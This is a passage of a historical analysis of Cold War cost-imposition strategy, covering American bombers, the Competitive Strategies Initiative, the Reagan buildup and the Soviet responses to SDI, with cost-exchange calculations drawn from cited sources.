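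Calculating a cost-exchange ratio from this would require knowing what American bombers cost over the same years. Lepingwell cites the physicist Herbert York's estimate that the United States had spent $50 billion on air defence since 1948. That figure cannot be the denominator, because it covers American defences against Soviet aircraft, not the American bombers that the Soviets were defending against.

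There is good evidence that American officials wanted the Soviets to spend this money. In December 1974 Schlesinger, then secretary of defence, told President Ford that a bomber like the B-1 would "force large air defense expenditures" that might otherwise go to more worrying Soviet programmes. In his annual report two months later, he said much the same about cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft that fly low to avoid radar. Schlesinger named the response he expected before it happened, which is evidence that most claims about cost imposition lack. He had other reasons for wanting the B-1 and was trying to persuade a president to support it, but his stated aim was to divert Soviet spending.

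There is less evidence that the spending followed. Balzer says that Soviet spending on territorial air defence rose by 8 percent in the mid-1980s as the Reagan administration fielded the B-1, cruise missiles and the Pershing II, a medium-range ballistic missile. If air defence still took 15 percent of the military budget, a single rise of 8 percent would add 1.2 percent to that budget. If the military budget was, say, 15 percent of output, its share of output would rise by about 0.2 percentage points. If the 8 percent was a yearly rate and lasted five years, the increase would be about 1 point, with output unchanged. The larger increase would matter to an economy in difficulty, but the B-1 would account for only part of it, because cruise missiles and the Pershing II were being fielded too.

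### Would the Soviets have paid anyway?

In the 1960s, McNamara cut back development of a bomber designed to fly close to the ground, and the United States held its strategic forces level. Soviet spending on air defence stayed high, and expensive defences against low-flying aircraft appeared in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Balzer uses this history to show that American restraint did not calm the Soviet leadership. It is also rough evidence against the claim that new American bombers drove Soviet spending, since the spending continued without one.

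The test is imperfect because the United States never gave up bombers. It kept a large force of B-52s, and Soviet planners could not be sure what would replace them. The comparison shows what happened when the Americans delayed a new bomber, but not what the Soviets would have done if the Americans had scrapped the old ones.

Lepingwell's research complicates the idea that bureaucratic habit explains the rest. He found that the air-defence service tried to influence policy but usually failed, and that its persistent lobbying reversed a General Staff decision only once. This counts against Ekman's suspicion that the service was strong enough to win its money regardless, and against Marshall's proposition that branches of the Soviet military generally kept their shares by striving for them. On Lepingwell's account, the General Staff assessed threats and allocated resources fairly rationally.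 Habit affected the service's own work, in how it trained and in the lessons it failed to learn from regional wars.

He gives a different reason why the spending continued after the 1972 treaty limited missile defences. The General Staff gave the service a growing role in protecting supply routes and rear areas during a conventional war. The service also kept its old mission of defending the homeland, partly as a hedge against new American bombers. Those bombers could influence the homeland mission, but the conventional role would have existed without any American intercontinental bombers, because NATO had plenty of aircraft in Europe.

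American bombers probably sustained some Soviet spending on air defence over three decades, but neither the size of that effect nor the extra effect of the B-1 is known. The case also shows a tension in Marshall's method, because a rival strongly disposed to spend on something is easier to predict, which lowers the initiator's risk, but would also have spent more of the money anyway. A cost-imposing strategy works best when the rival's habits make the kind of response predictable but the amount it spends depends on what the initiator does. For Soviet air defence, there is much better evidence about the kind of response than about how much spending American bombers caused.

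Stealth aircraft, which are hard for radar to detect, were supposed to continue the strategy. Countering them could cost Moscow "tens of billions of rubles", according to *The Competitive Strategies Concept* (1989) from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative Washington think tank. Marshall cited the line of bombers from the B-52 to the B-1B and the stealthy B-2 as a successful competitive strategy because it kept diverting Soviet money into anti-aircraft weapons.

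For the B-2 this was a forecast, since the aircraft first flew three months after the Heritage paper appeared. It was plausible because a bomber that existing radars cannot find makes those radars less valuable. But a stealth aircraft could also be too effective to provoke more Soviet spending, if it left the Soviets with no countermeasure worth buying. The Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991, before the B-2 entered service, so this part of the forecast was never properly tested.

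Marshall was more cautious about the record than some who cited it, such as Weinberger, who had listed the bombers as a historical success in his reports to Congress. In a February 1988 talk quoted by Andre, Marshall said that officials in earlier cases had tried to shape Soviet spending, but that "little staff work was done, little detailed analysis". The payoffs had seemed almost self-evident to them, and they had perhaps made rough estimates of cost exchange without considering when each side would pay.

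### The Competitive Strategies Initiative

Weinberger wanted the Pentagon to do this work systematically. In February 1986 he announced that competitive strategies would be a major theme of his department for the rest of Reagan's presidency. He acted largely on the advice of Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who had worked with Marshall at RAND. Weinberger chaired a Competitive Strategies Council, which included the heads of the services and first met in May 1987. It oversaw a steering group and an office of four officers and a civilian assistant.

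Many people in the Pentagon doubted they needed any of this. When Weinberger's staff asked for examples of programmes that supported the initiative, a senior official in one of the services replied in writing that his service's current budget plan was "a competitive strategy". The staff also asked for lists of the ten most promising technologies and the ten most promising weapons. Officials argued over what belonged on the lists, because a place might bring money, and the lists proved of little use. The Joint Staff took sixteen months to produce a draft of a separate list of key military missions.

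The fifteen members of the first task force had three months to study a conventional war in Europe. They started from more than 100 Soviet vulnerabilities, narrowed them to 38 that the West might exploit, and found only 19 of direct military interest to the Pentagon. From these they developed four proposals. NATO would attack Soviet air bases, mostly with unmanned aircraft and missiles. It would use long-range weapons to hit armoured forces before they reached the front. It would also disrupt the command of Warsaw Pact troops and prepare counter-offensives elsewhere to exploit Soviet reluctance to fight a long war in several regions.

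These were plans for winning a war, and making the Soviets overspend was at most a side effect. The office used eight criteria to choose topics, and none concerned what a response would cost Moscow. The criteria did include whether a strategy would change how the Soviets viewed the military balance, and whether every American service would have a substantial interest in the result.

A committee then ran war games to test the four proposals, and the Heritage paper reports that NATO's forces did much better with the recommended weapons. Early estimates put the cost of those weapons at $15 billion to $60 billion over six years. Later Pentagon estimates raised it to $20 billion to $25 billion a year beyond planned budgets, which Heritage calculated as 5 to 10 percent of all NATO defence spending.

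Critics also said that the task force had paid too little attention to Soviet responses. Heritage, which supported the initiative, recommended a review of whether new tactics or weapons could defeat the task force's proposals. This was a serious failing, because the rival's response is the second of the method's three moves, and nobody can plan the third without it. According to the critics, the first full trial of Marshall's method had produced a list of good but expensive weapons that the Pentagon could have drawn up without it.

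The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, were the strongest opponents. They feared that civilian planners would use the concept to challenge their choice of weapons. General Robert Herres, their vice chairman, insisted that the council's recommendations go through the normal planning and budgeting process, where the services had great influence. Heritage judged that this would give the Joint Chiefs a veto in practice.

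A second task force studied long-range non-nuclear weapons in the second half of 1988, but by then the initiative had lost two of its sponsors, Weinberger and Allison. The council held its sixth and last meeting that September, and Frank Carlucci, Weinberger's successor, put the programme on hold in the final weeks of the Reagan administration. George Bush had endorsed it during his presidential campaign, but his administration moved its office out of the secretary's staff to a position five levels below the secretary. The Pentagon replaced only one of the officers who rotated to other posts, and for most of 1990 a single officer ran the office without an assistant.

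In July 1990 the Pentagon formed a group of senior officials to consider how to adapt competitive strategies to the changes in Eastern Europe. The group was still meeting when Andre finished his history that November, thirteen months before the Soviet Union dissolved.

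## The Reagan buildup: what was intended and whether Soviet spending answered

When Weinberger announced the Competitive Strategies Initiative in February 1986, the largest peacetime military buildup in American history was already ending. The defence budget had grown from about $176 billion in fiscal year 1981 to more than $276 billion in 1985, according to Kansas State University's short biography *Caspar Weinberger*. That is a rise of 57 percent in nominal terms, or about 30 percent after inflation, since prices rose by roughly a fifth over those four years. After 1985 the budget grew more slowly than inflation.

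The US defence budget rose from 5.0 percent of gross national product in 1980 to 6.3 percent in 1986, then fell to 5.7 percent in 1989, according to DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service. Weinberger had wanted a larger increase. In early 1982 the Department of Defense planned for the budget to grow from $227.8 billion in 1982 to $325.9 billion in 1987, both in 1983 dollars. This was growth of 7.4 percent a year after inflation, which Congress did not sustain.

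The growth in military spending had begun before Reagan took office. Harold Brown, President Carter's secretary of defence, wrote in his last annual report, in January 1981, that his new budget was the sixth real increase in six years, and he planned increases for each of the next four. After Congress began trimming Reagan's requests, the Heritage Foundation's *What Price Defense* calculated that Reagan's spending for 1982 to 1986 would come to only $116 billion more than Carter had requested for the same years. That is about $23 billion a year, or 0.6 percent of American output at the time.

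The right figure depends on the baseline. The 1.3-point figure compares Reagan's peak with a military share held at its 1980 level, although Carter had not planned to keep it there. The 0.6 percent figure compares Reagan with Carter's plans, which Congress might not have funded.

The money paid for new nuclear weapons, including the large land-based MX missile and the Trident submarine. It also revived the B-1 bomber, which Carter had cancelled. The army got M-1 tanks and Apache helicopters, and the navy refitted several old battleships. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *Caspar Weinberger and The U.S. Military Buildup, 1981–1985*, a review of Edward Keefer's official Pentagon history, says Carter's last two years in office set the course for much of this modernization.

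### What the documents asked for

Planning papers can show an intention to impose costs if they state a goal of raising Soviet spending or shifting it into less dangerous things. Three secret papers from 1982 and 1983 are the obvious places to look.

In March 1982 Weinberger signed the earliest, the Defense Guidance for fiscal years 1984 to 1988, a 125-page document setting out what the armed services should plan and budget for. Richard Halloran, the New York Times reporter who obtained a leaked account of it, described it in *Protracted Nuclear War* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2008). None of its six nuclear objectives concerned the Soviet economy. They were to deter a Soviet attack, prevent nuclear blackmail, support allies, deny the Soviet Union victory if war came, limit damage, and keep some nuclear weapons in reserve throughout.

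The guidance also covered peacetime competition. The Times reported in 1982 that the Pentagon wanted weapons that would be hard for the Soviets to counter, impose disproportionate costs on them, and make their earlier investments obsolete. These criteria fit Mahnken's later definition of cost imposition, and their reported purpose was to put pressure on an economy already burdened by military spending. The idea had therefore reached the Pentagon's main planning document four years before the Competitive Strategies Initiative. But it was a rule for choosing weapons, and it included no target for Soviet spending and no expectation of collapse.

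The plan could also have exhausted the United States, because fighting a long nuclear war would require weapons and communications that survived repeated attacks. General David Jones, the departing chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned in 1982 that trying to do everything for such a war could become "a bottomless pit".

In May 1982 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 32, the White House's *U.S. National Security Strategy* (1982). Two of its global objectives concerned Soviet resources. One was to limit Soviet military capabilities by strengthening American forces, negotiating arms control agreements and keeping militarily useful technology out of Soviet hands. The other was to foster "restraint in Soviet military spending" and to weaken Moscow's alliances by making the Soviet Union "bear the brunt of its economic shortcomings".

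An initiator trying to exhaust a rival through arms competition would not want the rival to restrain its military spending. Suppose a country produces 98 units, receives another 2 units' worth of cheap Western credit and technology, and spends 15 on its armed forces. An arms race meant to exhaust it would push the 15 up to 18 or 20. Directive 32 instead targets the 2 units from the West. Left with 98 units, the country's leaders may decide to spend only 14 on arms. If they refuse to cut, their households and factories lose the 2 units, and the military burden rises from 15.0 to 15.3 percent of available resources without any extra spending on weapons.

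Reagan's advisers did not expect the Soviets to cut military spending. The directive includes a forecast that the Soviet military would keep expanding and modernizing despite growing pressure on the economy. According to a related 1982 strategy paper in the Reagan Library's files, Soviet leaders were probably ready to accept sacrifices to sustain that expansion. A rival that keeps spending under such pressure is a promising target for exhaustion, but the stated objective was still to get the Soviets to spend less.

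Directive 32 put nuclear modernization first overall. For the other forces, Reagan's priorities were, in order, readiness, command and communications, supplies for a longer war, mobility, and new equipment. Training, fuel and spare parts make an army more useful if war breaks out, but they give a rival little reason to buy anything new. If Reagan had chosen purchases to provoke a Soviet response, he would probably have ranked new equipment higher.

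Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 75, *U.S. Relations with the USSR*, in January 1983. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia then on the National Security Council staff, drafted it, according to the State Department's published record. The directive called for resisting Soviet expansion abroad, putting internal pressure on the Soviet system, and negotiating. Resistance abroad was to remain the primary focus. The internal pressure was meant to move the Soviet Union towards a more pluralistic political and economic system, "within the narrow limits available to us".

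The economic passage of National Security Decision Directive 75 comes closest to a strategy of exhaustion. It called for the United States to avoid subsidizing the Soviet economy or "unduly easing the burden of Soviet resource allocation ...", because relief would weaken the pressure for structural change. Soviet leaders were to choose between tanks and consumer goods without Western help. The administration hoped this pressure would lead to reform, which would in time make the Soviet Union less aggressive.

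The word "costs" appears repeatedly in Directive 75, but not in connection with Soviet weapons purchases. American policy was to keep Soviet costs high in Afghanistan, raise the costs of Cuba's role in southern Africa, and impose costs on Moscow for the repression in Poland. These were penalties for particular acts, and a government could escape them by stopping the act. The directive instead described a steady rise in American military spending as the most important way to show American resolve and staying power.

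The same paper concedes that the United States lacked the resources for all the forces its own strategy required. It warns against expecting quick results and describes the policy as a search for a "stable and constructive long-term basis" for relations. Neither Directive 32 nor Directive 75 sets the economic exhaustion of the Soviet Union as a goal. The grand strategy stated in a later White House directive, *NSDD 238*, doesn't either. It was to avoid nuclear war while preventing any hostile power from dominating Europe and Asia.

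### Technology, credit and oil

The economic pressure in Directive 75 relied mostly on trade. Washington wanted its allies to limit their purchases of Soviet gas to what they had contracted for through the first line of a new Siberian pipeline. It also sought to restrict exports of some oil and gas equipment and to add critical technologies to the list kept by COCOM, the committee through which Western governments coordinated export controls. It wanted government-backed loans to the Soviet Union to have higher down payments and shorter repayment periods.

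The directive allowed non-strategic trade, such as grain, to continue as long as the West did not subsidize it or come to depend on it. The grain exemption fits both sides of the argument over whether this was an economic war. The Soviet Union badly needed imported grain, so allowing the sales could be evidence against an economic war, but the sales also drained foreign currency that could have bought Western machinery.

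Oil probably mattered more to Soviet income than any of these controls. High prices in the 1970s had brought the Soviet Union large export earnings. In the mid-1980s Saudi Arabia raised its output, the price fell sharply, and Soviet reserves of foreign currency began to run down. Martin and Annelise Anderson, who both served in the Reagan administration, hint in a book that this was more than coincidence, according to a review in The Washington Times (2009). Their hint is thin evidence for a plan. The Saudis had their own reason to raise output, because they had cut production for years to hold up the price and had lost customers to other exporters.

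Whatever caused it, the fall in the oil price shouldn't count towards the effect of the arms buildup, because it reduced what the Soviet Union could afford without causing it to build any more missiles. A historian who credits American military spending with both the lost oil revenue and the extra cost of weapons has combined two different strategies.

### Campaign or hindsight

The best-known case for a deliberate campaign is Peter Schweizer's book *Victory*. According to the Publishers Weekly review, *Victory* argues that Reagan and his senior advisers planned a systematic strategy from 1982 to hasten the Soviet Union's end by attacking its basic economic and political weaknesses. The publisher's description, from Lume Books, adds that the administration cut Soviet income while driving Moscow to use up more of its assets.

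Schweizer interviewed many of the people involved, including Weinberger, Secretary of State George Shultz and four of Reagan's national security advisers. Kwitny (1994), in *How Our Guys Won the Cold War*, a review for the Los Angeles Times, was impressed that high-level CIA operatives had also talked to Schweizer. But by then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and these men had strong reason to remember the collapse as something they had planned. Schweizer argues only that the administration tried to speed it up. As American Heritage's *Postscript To The Cold War* (2025) points out, he does not deny that the Soviet Union might well have crumbled without Reagan's help.

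Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, took the opposite view in *The Great Transition*, published the same year as Schweizer's book. He argued that the Cold War ended because a new generation of Soviet leaders concluded that their own system and foreign policy had failed, and that American military pressure did not bring them to this conclusion. On this reading, Reagan's buildup was meant for deterrence and bargaining, and its admirers claimed only after the Soviet collapse that it had exhausted the Soviet Union.

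The secret directives and the Pentagon's public statements both support Garthoff on the purpose of the weapons. Weinberger told Congress in 1982 that if the Soviet buildup continued, the American ability to deter aggression would be "inexorably weakened". Members of both parties similarly argued that the Soviets were still investing heavily, the balance in Europe was poor, and American equipment needed replacing, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Strengthening America's Defense*. The public statements are weaker evidence than the directives, because an administration is unlikely to have announced a plan to bankrupt its rival.

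Schweizer's case is stronger on economic pressure in general. The interagency study behind Directive 75, published as the State Department's *Study Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Group on U.S.-Soviet Relations*, examined how vulnerable the Soviet system was to outside leverage and how economic relations could serve American interests. Pipes later claimed that subversion went considerably beyond the directive he had drafted. If he was right, some officials were doing more than the directive describes, but subversion in Poland or Afghanistan is not an arms race.

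Reagan had spoken of economic victory in a speech as early as 1963, so the idea was not invented afterwards. The Washington Times (2012), reviewing a book on his strategists, reports that as a candidate he came to believe that the Soviet economy was close to a crisis. He thought that if Soviet leaders were pushed to the edge of insolvency, they would negotiate to reduce nuclear weapons and end the Cold War.

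This belief does not fit neatly into either reading. Reagan wanted to strain the Soviet economy, as Schweizer says, but he wanted to do it to persuade Soviet leaders to bargain. Pressing a rival until it agrees to bargain is a different plan from pressing until it breaks, though nobody could distinguish the two while the pressure was building. Reagan did bargain, and in 1987 he and Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated their countries' intermediate-range missiles.

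Some American analysts also saw the continuing pressure as a burden on Moscow. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1* includes an assessment that if Gorbachev stopped SDI and deflected the buildup, the 1990s would be "much easier for the USSR". That was a reason not to give up the programmes for little in return, but it does not explain why the United States started them.

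Some officials chose weapons partly for the costs they would impose on the Soviet Union, and Reagan thought economic strain would make Soviet leaders more willing to negotiate. But the two directives he signed in 1982 and 1983 did not make it policy to exhaust the Soviet Union through an arms race.

### What Soviet spending did

Whatever Washington intended, the Soviet Union may or may not have spent more in response. A fairly small Soviet increase would have been enough for the exchange to favour the United States. If the Soviet economy was half the size of the American one and carried a military burden of 15 percent, and Reagan's additions to Carter's plans raised the American burden by 0.6 points, the Soviet burden had to rise by more than 0.6 points in response. That would have made the Soviet military budget about 4 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. Counting the full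 1.3-point rise in the American burden since 1980, the figure is about 9 percent.

Published Soviet budgets cannot show whether Moscow spent more in response to the buildup. The government released a single defence figure each year that left out most of the cost, until Gorbachev announced a total in 1989 that was nearly four times as large. The CIA therefore estimated spending by counting weapons, ships and units and working out what each would cost to build and run. Its totals could quite possibly have been off by 10 percent or so. Its trends are more reliable, because an analyst who makes the same mistake every year still gets the direction right.

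In 1983 the CIA told Congress that Soviet military spending had grown by 4 to 5 percent a year until the mid-1970s but by only about 2 percent a year from 1976, and that weapons purchases had hardly grown since then. This period included the years when Brown was reporting successive real increases in American military spending. If the two budgets were closely linked, Soviet spending should have grown faster.

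The CIA's later estimates show no sharp acceleration after 1981 either. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein concluded from them in 1994 that Soviet military spending had stayed roughly constant through the 1980s, and that neither Carter's increases nor Reagan's had affected it much. This rules out a large response, but not a response of 4 percent spread over several years, which would have been enough for the United States to come out ahead by the narrower of the two calculations.

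The timing makes a small response even harder to find. Moscow had largely settled its five-year economic plan for 1981 to 1985 before Reagan took office, so the plan for 1986 to 1990 was the first that could have fully reflected his buildup. By then the American defense budget had stopped growing in real terms and Gorbachev was in power. He began cutting Soviet forces in 1989.

Estimates of the total Soviet military burden in the 1980s range from about 12 to 25 percent of output. The Heritage Foundation used 15 percent, and Gorbachev's memoirs give 20. Even a well-documented rise in that share would not prove that the Soviets were reacting to the American buildup. If military spending grows by 2 percent a year and output by only 1 percent, a burden of 15 percent becomes 15.9 percent after six years. The Soviet economy was slowing for reasons unrelated to the American buildup, so the share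 would probably have risen somewhat even if Soviet planners had ignored American spending.

Russian documents that became available after 1991 give more detail on individual weapons. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War* uses the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. The paper is about SDI, but it also describes a clear Soviet response to a different American weapon. In 1984 the United States twice tested a missile that a fighter aircraft could launch at a satellite. Two weeks after the second test, the Soviet government decided to develop its own version, called Kontakt, for the MiG-31 fighter.

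Kontakt is the strongest case of an American move leading to Soviet spending, and Podvig calls it clearly a direct response. But two weeks is too short to think of a weapon and design a programme for it, so the engineers had probably prepared their proposal beforehand and were waiting for an occasion to present it. They used what Podvig describes as a proven argument, that the Soviet Union had to have systems like those of the United States. The programme was also small, and the interceptor never reached flight tests, which its designers had expected to start in 1989.

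Podvig's documents show that American weapons could help Soviet designers win approval for things they already wanted to build. This supports Marshall's point about bureaucratic interests with evidence from the Soviet side, and it limits how much of the resulting spending can be attributed to American strategy. In July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved a large research programme in answer to SDI, but most of its projects already existed. Kataev's papers cover particular strategic programmes, however, and do not show how the whole military budget changed.

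Air defence is the other area with some evidence of a response. The rise Balzer reports for the mid-1980s could exceed the 0.6 points the United States had to beat, but only if it was a yearly rate that lasted several years, American weapons caused all of it, and the money did not come from elsewhere in the Soviet military budget. Nobody has established any of these conditions.

### What the buildup cost the United States

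American finances are much easier to trace than Soviet ones. The federal deficit grew from $79 billion in 1981 to $221 billion in 1986, and federal debt held by the public rose from about a quarter of output to about two-fifths over the decade. According to the biographical entry *Weinberger, Caspar*, critics said the defence budgets had made the deficit balloon and would eventually hurt the national and world economies.

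The buildup's share of the deficit again depends on the baseline. Reagan's military spending exceeded Carter's plans by $116 billion, about an eighth of the roughly $955 billion in deficits from 1982 to 1986. If military spending had stayed at its 1980 share of output, it would have been nearly $60 billion lower in 1986 alone, or about a quarter of that year's deficit. Tax cuts, the recession of 1981 and 1982, and rising interest payments account for much of the rest.

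The United States could borrow far more than the Soviet Union could, much of it from foreign investors. American households could therefore keep consuming while the government bought more weapons, and taxpayers paid later through interest on the debt. Directive 75's limits on credit were meant to make borrowing harder for Moscow. The greater ability to borrow helped the United States at least as much as any particular weapon did, but the two cost ratios do not include it.

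American politics still limited the buildup. The Heritage Foundation complained that public pressure to lower the deficit was behind much of the budget cutting in Congress, and after 1985 Weinberger could no longer get the increases he asked for. Real growth in the defense budget under Reagan lasted about four years, while Marshall's method assumed fifteen or twenty. The Department of Defense told Congress in 1988 that it had "yet to see any slackening of the growth of Soviet military power". The Pentagon had an interest in stressing the Soviet threat, but if its assessment was right, the American buildup ended before the Soviet one did.

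## The Strategic Defense Initiative and the Soviet answer

SDI took up only a small part of the Reagan buildup, but people who believe arms competition broke the Soviet Union usually give it a leading role. They argue that SDI opened a contest in advanced technology that the Soviet economy could not sustain, and that Soviet leaders realized this, looked for concessions to make, and eventually accepted defeat. Podvig cites Schweizer's *Victory* as an example of this argument. The argument holds only if SDI frightened the Soviet leadership into either spending heavily on an answer or giving something up to avoid that expense.

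### What Reagan announced and what Congress paid for

Reagan announced the programme in a televised speech on 23 March 1983. He asked what would happen if Americans could "intercept and destroy strategic ballistic missiles before they reached our own soil". He did not describe a design or name a price. An administration paper in the Reagan Library calls SDI a research programme to find out whether such defences were feasible.

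That summer a team of specialists worked out what the research should include. Gerold Yonas, a physicist who led its panel on lasers and particle beams, later became SDI's first chief scientist. In *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, Yonas recalls a five-year plan costing $25 billion. In the spring of 1984 the Pentagon set up an organization to run the programme.

The General Accounting Office (GAO) audits federal spending for Congress. Its *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993) gives a total of $30.4 billion for the Strategic Defense Initiative in fiscal years 1985 to 1993, including money spent by the Department of Energy. That is about $3.4 billion a year, well under 0.1 percent of American output. Congress provided on average 29 percent less than the administration asked for. Beam weapons, which attracted the most attention, received about $4.9 billion of the total, according to another GAO report.

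Some of this work would have gone ahead without SDI. The new organization took over most of the Army's advanced missile-defence research, much of the Pentagon's work on lasers and particle beams, and part of an Air Force programme for tracking objects in space. For this reason, GAO warns against comparing SDI's budget directly with earlier missile-defence spending. SDI therefore added less than $30.4 billion to US spending, though nobody knows how much less.

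The United States never built the shield. In December 1986 Reagan approved the outline of a first stage, called Phase I, with interceptors in space and on the ground. The Pentagon's estimate of its cost fell from $145.7 billion in June 1987 to $55.3 billion in November 1989, as planners redesigned the system, reduced quantities and changed their method of estimating. In 1991 President Bush redirected the programme towards defence against small or accidental attacks, and in 1993 the Clinton administration renamed it.

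### Nitze's test

In a speech in Philadelphia on 20 February 1985, Paul Nitze, an experienced arms control negotiator advising Reagan and Secretary of State Shultz, proposed a way to decide whether a shield was worth building. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech, he and Shultz had developed its main ideas before meeting the Soviet foreign minister that January. They wanted deep cuts in nuclear weapons over ten years, followed by a "period of transition" to non-nuclear defences (speech quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2010).

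Nitze set two conditions for the defences. They had to be able to survive an attack, because otherwise, as Time reported, they would be tempting targets. They also had to be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding more defence had to cost less than adding the offence to beat it.

Suppose it costs the United States $30 million to stop one more warhead and the Soviet Union $20 million to add another to offset it. The cost-exchange ratio, *r*, is 0.67, so the shield fails Nitze's test. But if the Soviet economy is half the size of the American one, the burden ratio, *b*, is 1.33, so the shield can still strain the Soviet Union more than the United States.

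Now suppose a new warhead costs the Soviet Union $60 million. The shield then meets Nitze's condition, and *r* is 2 if the Soviet Union tries to keep up. But it has little reason to try, since each addition costs it twice as much as the American response. If it gives up, *r* is zero. Nitze's condition was meant to make the Soviet Union give up, so its purpose was to persuade the Soviet Union rather than exhaust it.

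Both examples assume that the Soviet Union answers with more warheads. It could instead use decoys, make its missiles harder to hit, or build a shield of its own. Lambeth and Lewis (1988) estimated in *The Strategic Defense Initiative in Soviet Planning and Policy*, a report for the US Air Force, that offsetting an American network of space-based interceptors might cost Moscow the equivalent of $12 billion over two decades. Imitating the network could cost ten times as much or more. Dividing these figures by the Pentagon's highest and lowest estimates for Phase I gives a rough idea of how much the choice between offsetting and imitating mattered.

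| Soviet answer | *r* if Phase I costs $145.7 billion | *r* if Phase I costs $55.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Offset the shield ($12 billion) | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Imitate the shield ($120 billion) | 0.82 | 2.2 |

The network Lambeth and Lewis considered differed from Phase I, and their figures depend on an assumed exchange rate between dollars and roubles. If the Soviet economy was half the size of the American one, *b* is double each figure in the table. On these estimates, offsetting the shield would have strained the Soviet Union less than building it strained the United States, even after allowing for the smaller Soviet economy. Imitating the shield would have strained the Soviet Union more than the United States in both columns.

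### Was Soviet overspending an aim?

The Pentagon's secret planning guidance of 1982 had called for weapons that would impose disproportionate costs on Moscow, so the idea was available when Reagan gave his speech. There is little about it in SDI's own documents. The closest match is one of the five Phase I objectives that GAO reproduces, to "stress Soviet reaction cycle", which could mean making Soviet responses expensive or only making Soviet planners rush. The others included denying the Soviets the objectives of a first strike and defeating limited attacks. The list dates from the deployment plan, more than three years after the speech, so it cannot show why Reagan started the programme.

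Officials more often described SDI as a source of bargaining power. The White House called it a main inducement for the Soviets to negotiate deep cuts. Before the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, Shultz advised Reagan to "give them the sleeves from our vest on SDI", meaning that the United States should trade away something it did not yet have. But Reagan seems to have wanted the shield itself, and he would not accept the limits on testing that a trade required.

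Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, reportedly called SDI "the greatest sting operation in history". The remark, the best-known claim that the programme was a trick, appeared in a 1989 magazine profile, after he had left office. It could refer to an attempt to draw Moscow into overspending or into making concessions. Yonas, the chief scientist, rejected the claim, saying "there was no sting, there was no plan". He would have known about a plan that shaped the research, though perhaps not about one confined to the White House.

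Evidence from the time supports the view that SDI was intended for defence and bargaining. A 1984 Pentagon study cited by Podvig also includes the hope that it would make large missiles a poor investment for Moscow. The claim that SDI was meant to bankrupt the Soviet Union rests mainly on what people said afterwards.

### The Soviet industry's answer

The Soviet government immediately accused Reagan of trying to make the United States safe from retaliation so that it could strike first, but for some time it did little else about his plan. Kataev, the party official whose papers Podvig studied, kept notes on the agenda of the Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated weapons development. None of its roughly twenty meetings in the third quarter of 1983 concerned the American programme. Lambeth and Lewis noticed the delay from outside and attributed it to Moscow's preoccupation with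 the new American missiles that reached Europe that winter.

The commission appointed a panel under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to assess lasers and particle beams. The panel concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototypes of such weapons before about 2000. Podvig's evidence for this is a 1986 Soviet memorandum and an interview with a former official, but the conclusion fits earlier Soviet experience. The Soviets had ended Terra-3, a large missile-defence laser programme, in 1978 because the lasers could not destroy warheads.

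Despite the panel's conclusion, the arms industry proposed a Soviet counterpart to SDI. Internal reports that cast doubt on the American programme also recommended more research on beam weapons, which may have strengthened the industry's case. Some political and military leaders worried that missile defences would make war more likely, but such concerns rarely figured in decisions to approve weapons. Those leaders also had no alternative plan.

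On 15 July 1985 the party and government leadership approved the industry's package, a largely symmetric response made up of two groups of projects under different ministries. D-20 covered ground-based defences, and SK-1000 covered space-based and anti-satellite weapons. The aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the country needed a multi-layered defence, but the leadership did not commit to deploying anything. Podvig thinks the American debate at the time over whether to stop observing the limits of the SALT II arms treaty contributed to the decision.

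Many of the projects were old. D-20 centred on the A-135 system for defending Moscow, which the government had first approved in 1978. It also included S-550, a mobile system that continued work begun in the early 1960s. SK-1000 included two space-based weapons from the 1970s, a laser called Skif and an interceptor called Kaskad. It had new projects, such as space mines and a ground-based interceptor called Naryad-V, but it also took in nearly every Soviet launcher and satellite programme then under way, including the Mir space station and satellites for communication and navigation. Podvig suggests that the industry included the existing programmes to make their funding more secure.

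The size of the package is therefore a poor guide to what SDI cost Moscow. According to Yonas, the Energia rocket and the Buran space shuttle, both part of SK-1000, cost 16.5 billion roubles. The Soviet Union had begun building them years before Reagan's speech, so counting all of SK-1000 as a response to SDI would wrongly include them.

### The loss of Skif-DM

The Skif laser project had made little progress since 1976, because Soviet engineers had no laser suitable for space. In 1984 the ministry in charge ordered a demonstration spacecraft that would carry a laser from an aircraft programme. In July 1985 the leadership brought the first flight forward to 1986, although this meant launching little more than a mock-up, called Skif-DM. The industry wanted to prove that it could build large military systems in orbit.

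Engineers had largely finished the spacecraft by the autumn of 1986 and had equipped it to aim at targets it would release in orbit. But Gorbachev was now pressing the United States to keep its own tests out of space. In February 1987 the state commission overseeing the flight cancelled the target experiments and everything else that resembled a weapons test. The Politburo approved the launch only at the last moment.

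Energia lifted off on 15 May 1987 and worked well, but a guidance error sent the spacecraft it carried into the Pacific. *The strategic offense initiative?* (Westwick, 2008) gives the spacecraft's length as 37 metres and its weight as about 80 tonnes. Podvig thinks the failure spared Gorbachev a diplomatic embarrassment. Work on the project had stopped by September, without a formal decision to end it. Podvig found no evidence that research on the other beam weapons in SK-1000 continued after 1987.

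### The cheaper answer

On 14 October 1986, two days after the Reykjavik summit ended, the Politburo asked the military and the arms industry for ways of defeating an American missile defence. The Defence Council considered the results in July 1987, and the leadership approved them soon afterwards. The response was mostly asymmetric and also came in two programmes.

The first, Protivodeystviye ("counteraction"), would help Soviet missiles get past the defences. Engineers studied faster-burning engines, because a missile is easiest to see and hit while its engines are running. They also planned to protect missiles from lasers by coating them in heat-absorbing material and spinning them. Later in flight, decoys and manoeuvring warheads would confuse the interceptors. One design replaced a missile's single second stage with as many as ten, which would have given the defence many more targets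 early in the flight.

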